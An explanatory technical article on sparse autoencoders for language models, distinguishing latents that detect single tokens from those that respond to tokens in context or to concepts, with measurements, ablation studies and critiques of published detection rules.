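# Token latents and concept latents in sparse autoencoders

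## Dictionary latents, tokens and labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to break them into parts that people can understand. These parts are called latents, or "features" in many papers. Each latent is a direction in the model's activation space, and its activation at each position in a text is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present there. All the latents that one sparse autoencoder learns at one place in a model form a dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. A person, or more often another language model, then gives each latent a short label such as "mathematical text" or "DNA sequences".

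Researchers developed the method because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, so any one neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions. The Anthropic team found latents for Arabic script and DNA, and a great many that respond to a single word, or to a single word in one kind of text.

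### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The word "Pattern" can be split into " P" and "attern", and a single Arabic character can take two tokens. Adding a capital letter or a leading space also changes the token, so one English word usually has several entries in the vocabulary.

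The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. In GPT-2 Small this is a list of 768 numbers. The same token always gets the same embedding, whatever surrounds it (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 26 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total out in full. At one position, after layer $\ell$, it comes to

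$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention block of layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what its MLP added.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head reads information from the residual stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. In GPT-type models, it can only carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

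The word "bank" has the same embedding in "the river bank" and in "the bank raised its rates". In the first phrase, attention can carry information from "river" to the position of "bank", and the vector there can come to represent the side of a river. In the second, nothing before "bank" settles its meaning, and no latent at that position can respond to "rates" because it comes later.

So the activation at a position combines information from the current token, which enters through $h_0$ and through whatever the MLPs compute from it, with information that attention has brought from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so the identity of the current token can still take up part of the vector deep inside the model. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce that part along with the rest of the vector.

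### The sparse autoencoder

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector at each position at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after a given layer or the output of an MLP. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion such vectors. The autoencoder has two halves. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes the activations of all the latents, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

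$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weight matrices, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. The latent's decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction it adds when it fires. There are many more latents than dimensions in $x$. For example, one set of public dictionaries for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions.

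With so many directions available, there are countless ways to rebuild any given vector. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, therefore has two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S$, is a penalty that grows as more latents are active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given method and width, making the activations sparser usually makes the reconstruction of $x$ less accurate.

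Bricken and colleagues penalized the sum of the activations, known as L1, instead of the number of active latents, known as L0. L0 is the more obvious penalty, but it changes in whole-number steps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Training could lower the L1 penalty while leaving the same latents active, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length one.

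The loss does not measure what a direction means, so training keeps whatever directions lower it. A direction for one common word can lower the loss as much as a direction for a topic can.

The function $\sigma$ differs from one type of sparse autoencoder to another, and four versions come up repeatedly:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values as they are.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each position and sets the others to zero.
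- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of positions, $k$ per position on average, so that some positions use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

A latent fires, or is active, at a position when its activation there is above zero. Firing is rare. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 24,576 latents with an average of 32 active per position, or one in 768 in the largest dictionaries. With their BatchTopK method, the number active ranged from one at some positions to more than 80 at others.

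Dictionaries of this kind are now public for many models. Google's Gemma Scope 2, described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew on 3.9 million latents from six models, too many for anyone to read by hand.

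### How a latent gets its label

Training produces directions and numbers but doesn't name the latents. To name a latent, researchers run fresh text through the model, record where the latent fires, and collect excerpts, usually those with the highest activations. They mark the tokens on which it fired and show the excerpts to a person or a language model, who writes a short description. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives an example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". These phrases share only the word "the", and a natural label would be "idioms". The group estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

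EleutherAI found that descriptions written from the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly were narrow and fit its weaker activations poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, where labels scored significantly better when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

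A label then gets a score on excerpts that the labeller has not seen. In simulation scoring, a language model uses only the label to predict the latent's activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, which is simpler, the scoring model gets a mix of excerpts and picks out the ones that fit the label. For each latent, EleutherAI used fifty excerpts on which the latent fired, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and twenty random ones on which it did not. Fuzzing tests the label on single tokens. Each excerpt has some words marked, sometimes the ones on which the latent fired and sometimes others, and the scoring model judges whether the marks are right. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing results as an AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The main weakness of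 these scores is that a label that is too broad can easily pass a test on random excerpts.

A latent also affects what the model writes. The logit lens gives a quick estimate of this effect by multiplying a vector from inside the model (here the latent's decoder vector) by the model's output matrix, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent that fires strongly in a passage on cooking starch and whose top-scoring tokens include "food", "Foods" and "FOOD".

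### Two numbers that separate the kinds

Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI uses this example to show two ways a label can be wrong. The label "the word stop" covers every firing, but also many places where the latent doesn't fire. The label "stop after don't" covers only places where the latent fires, but misses the firings after "won't". Bricken and colleagues checked their latents for both problems. They called a latent specific if the supposed context is usually present when the latent fires, and sensitive if the latent usually fires when that context is present.

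The same two checks work with a single token in place of a context. Take the latent's top token, the one on which it fires most often, and compute:

- **top-token share:** of all the latent's firings, the share that fall on its top token;
- **coverage:** of all the occurrences of that token in the text, the share on which the latent fires.

The main kinds of latent differ in these two numbers. A token-identity latent's activation depends only on the current token; if the latent responds to just one word and its variants, it is a single-token latent. A token-in-context latent fires on a particular token, but only in a particular kind of text. A contextual concept latent responds to a meaning or situation across different tokens and wordings.

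In an invented example, a text of one million tokens contains "the" 50,000 times, including 2,000 times in passages about mathematics. "The" is the top token of all three latents below, including the topic latent, because it is so common.

| Latent | Firings | Firings on "the" | Top-token share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" everywhere | 50,500 | 49,500 | 98% | 99% |
| "the" in mathematics | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 3.8% |
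| mathematics as a topic | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% | 2.4% |

Top-token share cannot separate the latent for "the" everywhere (98%) from the latent for "the" in mathematics (95%), because a slightly noisier version of the general latent could easily score below the mathematical one. Their coverage differs by a factor of 26. But the mathematical latent has nearly the same coverage as the topic latent, so both measures are needed to distinguish all three.

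The top-activating excerpts used to label a latent show only places where it fires, so they provide much evidence about its top-token share but none about its coverage. Measuring coverage requires checking the occurrences of "the" on which the latent does not fire. Definitions in the literature can also fail to account for coverage. Cho and colleagues count a latent as single-token when, among other conditions, one word fills at least 60% of its twenty strongest activations, and a latent for "the" in mathematics could also meet that condition.

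These numbers depend on what counts as a firing, because a weak positive value that survives ReLU may fall below a JumpReLU threshold. In the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, but only 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at the strong ones. Coverage can also be low because another latent fires on some of the tokens, rather than because of context. The Arabic-script latent doesn't fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", and another Arabic latent fires in exactly those places.

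A low top-token share is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a latent fires on the names of the seven days of the week wherever they appear, and the names are equally common, its top-token share is only 14%. Yet its coverage is close to 100%, and the current token determines whether it fires. Another latent might fire on a few dozen linking words such as "therefore", each only some of the time. Both numbers are then low, as they are for the topic latent, but a short word list may still predict most of the firings. A latent whose firing can be predicted in this way is a lexical detector, whatever its label.

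Three questions remain. How can researchers tell token latents from concept latents across a whole dictionary, when two counts can classify only the clear cases? How common is each kind in each layer of a model? Why do labels so often name a concept when the latent detects a word?

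## Latents that respond to a single token

Latents that respond to single words were among the first that researchers found in these dictionaries. The 2023 forum post *really strong features found in residual stream* describes a dictionary of about 2,000 latents for layer 2 of a small model from EleutherAI's Pythia family. Most of these latents fired on one word or on a few related ones, such as "not" and "'t". Removing such a latent changed the model's predictions for the next word.

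The post also tests whether a latent depends on context by removing the earlier tokens of a text one at a time and checking whether the latent's activation on the last token drops. A latent that depends only on the current token should keep its full activation, but a latent for surnames lost about half of its activation when the first name was missing.

### Apostrophes and the letter P

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported latents that fire only on apostrophes, full stops, "the" or newline characters. For the apostrophe latent, number 556, they counted the tokens at each level of activation. Apostrophes made up most of the firings, especially the strong ones, though the weaker ones included other punctuation. They then removed the latent and looked at the logits, the scores from which the model computes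 the probability of each next token. The logit of "s" fell most, which makes sense if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's".

Latent 556 fires on only some apostrophes. A second latent covers the apostrophes in "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't", and a third covers those in "I'll" and "they'll". The search for latent 556 also found one for the apostrophes in "O'Brien" and "o'clock". At the apostrophe, the model hasn't yet processed the letter that follows, so only the preceding text can determine which of these latents fires.

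This makes latent 556 hard to classify. If the preceding word affects whether it fires, it is strictly a token-in-context latent, because the current token alone doesn't determine its activation. But nearly all its strong activations are on apostrophes, and Cunningham and colleagues did not report its coverage.

Bricken and colleagues found the opposite case in their smallest dictionary, which had 512 latents for the MLP of a one-layer model. Many of these latents fired strongly on one token, apparently on every instance of it. One example was " P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". The team called this a seeming bug, because a one-layer model can predict which tokens tend to follow " P" directly from the embedding, without the MLP.

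They explain this by saying that the model has many narrow directions for " P", each for a different context and with its own effect on the output, rather than one general direction. On their account, 512 latents are too few to separate these directions. They did find a range of narrower " P" latents in wider dictionaries (an instance of feature splitting), but they picked these out by hand instead of using their usual similarity measure.

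The puzzle doesn't arise in the residual stream, where the dictionary has to rebuild the token's embedding anyway.

### Three conditions on the strongest activations

Counting single-token latents across whole models requires a rule that a program can apply. Cho and colleagues proposed one in July 2026 and ran it on their 3.9 million latents. Their six models are GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The Gemma dictionaries come from Google's Gemma Scope, and the Llama and DeepSeek dictionaries come from Llama Scope. *Llama Scope* (2024), by He, Shu and colleagues, describes the training method for the latter. Cho and colleagues use a third family, BatchTopK dictionaries from independent researchers, only in the experiments that delete latents.

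The rule starts from a latent's twenty strongest activations on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two highest values, and let $t_i$ be the token in place $i$, ignoring capitals and leading spaces. Two numbers follow:

$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \qquad\qquad \text{lexical purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

Purity is the share of the twenty places that the most frequent word fills. Cho and colleagues count inflected forms such as "climbed" and "climbs" as one word. A latent is single-token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a complete word.

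A hypothetical latent has its highest activation, 10, on " triangle" and its second highest, 6, on " triangles". Fifteen of its top twenty tokens are forms of "triangle", and the other five are names of other shapes. Its gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 and its purity is 15/20 = 0.75, so it passes.

A token counts as a "complete word" here if it starts with the word-boundary marker, which in GPT-2 is a leading space. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe would fail this condition, as would a full stop. Bricken and colleagues' " P" would pass, although it is a word fragment. In GPT-2 Small, the condition cuts the count from 4,227 to 364.

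A more serious problem is that the gap ratio is meant to show that one word dominates, but the two values it compares can belong to the same word. One of Cho and colleagues' own examples, a latent for "follow", has a purity of 1.00 and a gap ratio of 0.40. All twenty places hold forms of "follow", so the two highest activations are both on forms of that word. The gap ratio then measures how unevenly the latent responds to its own word. A latent with an activation of exactly 10 on every form of "follow" would be a more dependable detector, but it would fail the test because its gap ratio would be zero.

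A gap of 0.3 is also easy to reach by chance, although Cho and colleagues call this threshold conservative. They compared it with random values for twenty tokens, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and found a 99th percentile of 0.77. That is far above 0.3, so many random cases would pass. The test's strictness comes mostly from its other two conditions.

The first dictionary for GPT-2 Small in Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives some idea of how much Cho and colleagues' rule misses. Its input is the residual stream before the first layer, where each vector consists only of the current token's embedding and a position vector. Its latents cannot respond to earlier words, so every one that fires is a token-identity latent, apart from any effect of position. Of the 24,576 latents, 331 meet the rule. The others may respond to groups of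 words, to fragments or punctuation, or to a single word too evenly to meet it. Those 331 are 91% of the single-token latents that the rule identifies in GPT-2 Small.

### Decoder vectors and embeddings

If a latent stands for one token, its decoder vector should point in roughly the same direction as that token's embedding. Cho and colleagues measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Latents that met the three conditions had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their top token, and other latents averaged 0.39. For 89% of the single-token latents, the token with the highest logit lens score was also the one that activated the latent most, compared with 12% of the others.

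The decoder vectors of single-token latents also point in more similar directions than those of other latents. In GPT-2's first dictionary, the average cosine between two single-token vectors was 0.103, compared with 0.022 for other latents. Cho and colleagues describe this as 4.7 times tighter clustering. These cosines correspond to angles of about 84 and 89 degrees, so even the single-token vectors are nearly at right angles.

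These measurements use the decoder vectors, while the three conditions use only activations, so the measurements test the rule independently. For GPT-2, this test is easier to pass than it looks, because the first dictionary has to reconstruct embeddings, and any dictionary that does this well will have decoder vectors that resemble them. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output scores, so the embedding comparison and the logit lens measure nearly the same thing.

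Later layers also provide some separate evidence of single-token latents. Cho and colleagues matched latents in neighbouring layers by the direction of their decoder vectors. The most similar pairs were overwhelmingly latents for proper names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", and within each pair the layer 5 and layer 6 labels referred to the same name. Attention has had several layers to add context by then, but the model still has a stable direction for the word itself.

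Most single-token latents are for tokens of middling frequency. In GPT-2's first dictionary, 66.5% of them are for tokens ranked 1,000th to 10,000th by frequency, compared with 26.7% of other latents. Only 5.7% are for the thousand most common tokens, compared with 20.4% of other latents. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because the model can rely on context for very common words like "of". That can't be the direct reason in this dictionary, because the vectors don't yet contain information from context.

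### Finding token latents by their direction

Almost no latents in Llama Scope meet the three conditions. The highest gap ratio is 0.17, compared with 0.76 in Gemma Scope. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an abstract covering 3.5 million latents from five models, reports that single-token latents are about 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's first layer as in Llama Scope's. It presents this as a difference between JumpReLU and TopK training.

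Cho and colleagues attribute Llama Scope's low gap ratios to a step after training. Llama Scope trains its autoencoders with TopK and then switches them to JumpReLU, with a threshold chosen to keep the average number of active latents the same. However, the switch leaves values above the threshold unchanged, and the final rescaling multiplies all of a latent's activations by the same constant. Neither operation changes the ratio between two strong activations, so the switch is unlikely to explain the low gap ratios. Llama Scope's latents may instead respond more evenly to their words, which would lower the gap ratio.

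For this reason Cho and colleagues also built a detector that needs no activations. It compares a latent's decoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and takes the token with the highest cosine similarity as the latent's target. The latent qualifies if that cosine is above 0.2 and the gap ratio, now computed from the two highest cosines, is in the top 1% for its layer. They found 2,872 single-token latents this way in Llama Scope's dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. All of them fired on their target token at least once in 4,096 passages. This is a weak test, but it suggests that Llama Scope does contain token latents and that the first method missed them.

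Under the 1% rule, the second detector can select at most 164 of a layer's 16,384 latents, however many of them are token latents. Its counts therefore can't show how common token latents are.

It also doesn't establish that a latent mainly detects its target token. Gemma, like GPT-2, uses one matrix for both embeddings and output scores, so a decoder vector that resembles a word's embedding also raises that word's score as the next token. In late layers, the detector may therefore pick up latents that fire just before a word. This seems to happen with a latent at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, whose target token is "al" but whose Neuronpedia label is "the word et". It probably fires on "et" and predicts the rest of "et al."

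### What happens when the latent is gone

Similar directions don't show that the model makes any use of a latent. To test that, Cho and colleagues took the latents from the second detector and ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through each model. Wherever a latent fired, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and let the model continue:

$$h' = h - f_i\,d_i \qquad\qquad \Delta_i = z'(t) - z(t)$$

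Here $z(t)$ is the final logit of the target token $t$ in the normal run, and $z'(t)$ is the same logit after the deletion. They averaged $\Delta_i$ over all positions where the latent fired. As controls, they deleted random latents that were in the same dictionary and had similarly strong activations.

They also measured whether a deletion disturbs the logit-lens reading of the token at any later layer, and whether the token's rank at the layer of the deletion stays within twice its earlier value, which they call recovery. A token that was in 40th place counts as recovered if it drops to 75th, but not if it drops to 90th.

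| Model and dictionaries | Layers where the logit falls | Median change in logit | Layers that disturb a later layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
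| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

In 178 of the 208 layers, deleting the token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the control latents did. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 are in Gemma-3-1B. Deleting the control latents had almost no effect on the token's logit in any layer, so the general damage from deleting a latent does not explain the drop.

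Most of the effects are small, though. If the other logits stay the same, the median fall cuts the token's odds by about 31% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The average change was −0.52 for numbers, −0.22 for function words and −0.06 for ordinary nouns.

It also matters which logit falls. A latent for "triangle" fires when the model has just read "triangle", and the "triangle" logit at that position is the score for "triangle" as the next word. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so "triangle" is rarely the correct prediction there. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe experiment is better evidence that a latent has a use, because the logit that fell most belonged to a token that often comes next.

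One could also object that subtracting a vector that resembles a token's embedding may lower that token's score whatever the latent does. Cho and colleagues tested this with controls whose decoder vectors were as close as possible to the same embedding. The single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. But close matches were rare, and in Llama Scope the typical control's cosine similarity to the embedding differed by 0.51 from that of the latent it was meant to match. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, even these poor matches lowered the token's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, so resemblance to the embedding explains part of the effect there, perhaps most of it.

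In the Gemma models, the effect of deleting a latent depends on how deep its layer is. With Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, deleting a latent in the first quarter of the layers lowered the final logit by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions disturbed later layers more than late deletions did, by 4 to 16 times in total across the four dictionary sets on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues conclude that early token latents feed the layers after them, while late ones act directly on the output.

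Part of this pattern follows from the set-up. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first quarter can affect about 22 later layers and one in the last quarter about three, so an effect summed over later layers will favour the early latent. The late-layer result may also include latents like the one for "al", which predict their target instead of detecting it. The trend is different in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average fall in the logit was 1.83 at layer 1, 0.99 at layer 16 and 0.28 at layer 29.

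### The same token in another dictionary

The dictionary families differ most visibly in recovery, which is 96–98% with Llama Scope and 62–71% with Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues call Llama Scope's latents locally redundant, meaning that other latents can stand in for a deleted one. Recovery is based on the token's rank at the layer where the latent was deleted, so it shows only whether the rest of the vector still points to the token, not whether later layers repair the damage. A redundant latent can still be important. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery in the table and also by far the largest median fall in the final logit. This is possible because a token that is well ahead of its rivals can lose a good deal of its score and keep its rank.

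Two comparisons within the Gemma models count against the activation function as the explanation. It was a plausible candidate because latents compete to be active under TopK but not under JumpReLU. In the first comparison, Cho and colleagues took 627 cases in which a Gemma Scope dictionary and a BatchTopK dictionary had a latent for the same token in the same layer. Deleting the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latent. In the second, they compared TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, for 142 tokens. Here the drop was larger for JumpReLU latents, at 311 places compared with 200 for TopK. If the activation function were responsible, the difference should have gone in the same direction both times. Recovery in the 627 pairs was practically the same for both families, at 67.5% and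 65.6%.

Cho and colleagues infer that the cause must be something else in the training recipe, such as the data, the width or the scaling of the decoder vectors. But the difference in recovery could come from the models rather than the dictionaries. Their abstract describes Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as being compared on the same base model, but no model in the study has both. Gemma Scope covers only Gemma models, and Llama Scope covers only Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

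The best evidence that the dictionary matters comes from comparisons within the same model and layer. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues varied how many latents a TopK dictionary may use at each position. Deleting a single-token latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active latents and 0.036 with 100. Each latent carries more of the token's information when fewer are active. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend, and the logit fell by about 0.04 whether an average of 14, 26 or 95 latents were active. The training recipe also had an effect when the activation function was the same. At the same layer, deleting latents from another group's JumpReLU dictionary lowered the logit roughly three times as much as deleting them from Gemma Scope's.

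Removing these directions therefore changes what the model computes, usually by a little. The effect can differ for another dictionary's latent for the same token, and how much it differs seems to depend on the token. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the Gemma Scope latent and deleting the BatchTopK latent disturbed the same number of later layers, to within two, in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens such as "operatorname", but in only 29% for function words. Deleting the latent for "al" at layer 22 lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

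## Latents that respond to a token only in certain contexts

A token-in-context latent activates on a particular token only in a particular kind of text. Bricken and colleagues found one for "the" in mathematical prose and another for "<" in HTML.

A latent that responds to a token only in certain contexts doesn't fit a division into token latents and concept latents. The invented latent used earlier, for example, responds to "the" in mathematical text. Predicting that it fires on every "the" would be right 3.8% of the time. Predicting that it fires throughout mathematical passages would also be wrong at most positions, because it fires on almost no other words. But predicting that it fires on "the" in mathematical text would be right for 1,900 of 2,000 occurrences, or 95%.

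Bricken and colleagues think it natural for an MLP to combine the current token with information that attention has brought from earlier tokens, but the number of latents that respond to a token only in certain contexts surprised them. In the second-largest of a series of six dictionaries, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to "the", each in its own contexts.

### "The" in mathematical prose

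Their most detailed example is latent 341 in their smallest dictionary, which has 512 latents. It fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, and it raises the scores of next words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", as well as some adjectives, such as "latter".

The latent also fires on some other words, including "special" and "this", which would be odd for a detector of "the". Bricken and colleagues' explanation is that these words, like "the", precede noun phrases in mathematical text, as in "special case" or "this function".

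They then looked for related latents in dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same model. To compare two latents, they computed the cosine similarity between their activations twice, once over the tokens on which the first latent fires and once over the tokens on which the second fires. They linked the pair if the higher value was above about 0.4. Taking the higher value helps because a narrow latent fires on only a small share of a broad latent's tokens, so their activations may differ considerably across all of those tokens but match closely on the tokens where the narrow latent fires.

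The wider dictionaries contain latents for particular technical fields, and these promote more specialized words:

| Kind of text | Width of dictionary | Phrases that the latent supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical prose in general | 512 | the denominator, the remainder, the theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | the dataset, the classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | the quotient, the subgroup |
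| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | the gauge, the Lagrangian, the spacetime |

This is feature splitting, and it divides latents by word as well as by field. The wider dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which tend to precede slightly different nouns. Latents from a smaller dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one, so the result isn't a tree.

A latent for a whole context can also split by token. The smallest dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and it seems to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents has three, one of which fires more on letters and another more on digits. These two promote much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives further digits much lower scores. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring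 digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. When they decoded the strings on which the third latent fires, they found ordinary text characters. One of the tokens it responds to most, "ICAgICAg", stands for six spaces.

Bricken and colleagues suggest indexing token-in-context latents by both token and context, as in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each kind of text. A latent for "the" in any context covers a whole row, the single base64 latent covers a whole column, and a latent for "the" in mathematics covers one cell or a small block of cells. They report that small dictionaries often have latents for whole rows and columns, and that these latents split into cells as the dictionary grows. A hundred tokens and a hundred contexts would give 10,000 cells but only 200 row and column names, so the scheme could make a large dictionary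 much easier to describe.

The grid is a simplification. The third base64 latent depends on what a string encodes, which is neither a token nor a kind of text in the usual sense, and latent 341 responds to tokens in other rows as well as to "the".

Splitting also makes it hard to count a model's "the" latents. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of very specific latents, and that a smaller one returns broader latents that cover roughly the same ground. They expect latents with similar effects on the output to have similar directions, which would explain why a small dictionary merges them. If they are right, the hundred or so "the" latents partly reflect the width the researchers chose, and a count from one dictionary is weak evidence about the model until dictionaries of other widths give a similar count.

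### The word, the subject or the coming noun phrase

Latent 341 could represent the word "the", the subject of mathematics, or the noun phrase that is about to come. The word alone doesn't explain when the latent fires, because it doesn't fire on "the" in non-mathematical text and does fire on "special" and "this". Someone who read only its strongest excerpts could miss this, since nearly every marked token there would be "the".

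The argument that these latents represent the subject of the text is based on feature splitting. The narrower latents differ mainly in their field, and each promotes its field's vocabulary. However, a latent that represented only the subject should fire throughout a mathematical passage, as the single base64 latent does throughout a base64 string.

The interpretation based on the coming noun phrase explains more of the evidence, including the latent's firings on "special" and "this", the words it promotes, and the separation of "the" from "a". It also fits the latent's place in the model, because the only MLP in a one-layer model is the last step before the output. But that place also weakens the argument. Bricken and colleagues point out that every latent in this model can be read both as a response to the input and as an effect on the output, so latent 341 is not unusual in having a sensible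 effect on the next word.

In ordinary text the three readings mostly predict the same firings, since "the" in a mathematical passage nearly always comes before a mathematical noun phrase. To separate them, one needs positions where they disagree:

| Position | Word | Subject | Coming mathematical noun phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" in a recipe | fires | silent | silent |
| "theorem" in a proof | silent | fires | silent |
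| "every" in a proof | silent | fires | fires |
| The second "the" in "the longer we iterate, the closer we get" | fires | fires | silent |

The published firings on "special" and "this" are the same kind of evidence as the row for "every". The last row would be the most useful addition because it removes only the noun phrase and keeps the word and the subject.

Deleting the latent is another way to test the readings, but it is less informative in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output scores is close to linear, so removing it lowers the scores of the same words in every passage. In a deeper model, later layers can turn the same change into different effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effects vary by checking whether deleting a latent changed the logits in the same direction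 across many contexts. They deleted one latent at a time, as Cho and colleagues did, but compared the result with the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so that the reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect of the deletion.

Hoang and colleagues used three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and found that few latents in any of them had one consistent effect. Latents linked to facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions. The effects of latents active in copying and rule-following tasks mostly scattered, which makes sense if the latent helps to copy a word that differs each time.

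The same measurement on a "the" latent would support the noun-phrase reading if deleting the latent made mathematical nouns less likely in every passage, even if the nouns differed between passages. If the affected words had nothing in common, the only description that held across passages would be of where the latent fires.

Even two latents that fire in the same places can differ in their effects. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starts and found a latent in each for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The two latents' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their effects on other tokens look like noise. Comparing the effects of latents should therefore focus on the few tokens that each one promotes most.

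Latent 341 is probably best described as firing when a mathematical noun phrase is about to start. Describing it as a detector of "the" in mathematical text would account for most of its strong firings, but not those on "special" and "this".

### One word with two meanings

A latent that fires on "bank" only in texts about money is a token-in-context latent. It has something in common with both token latents and concept latents, but a token latent for "bank" should also fire on the word in texts about rivers, and a concept latent for banking should also fire on "lender". Latents for a word like "bank" can show whether a dictionary separates meanings, while latents for "the" can't, because "the" means much the same in a proof and in a recipe.

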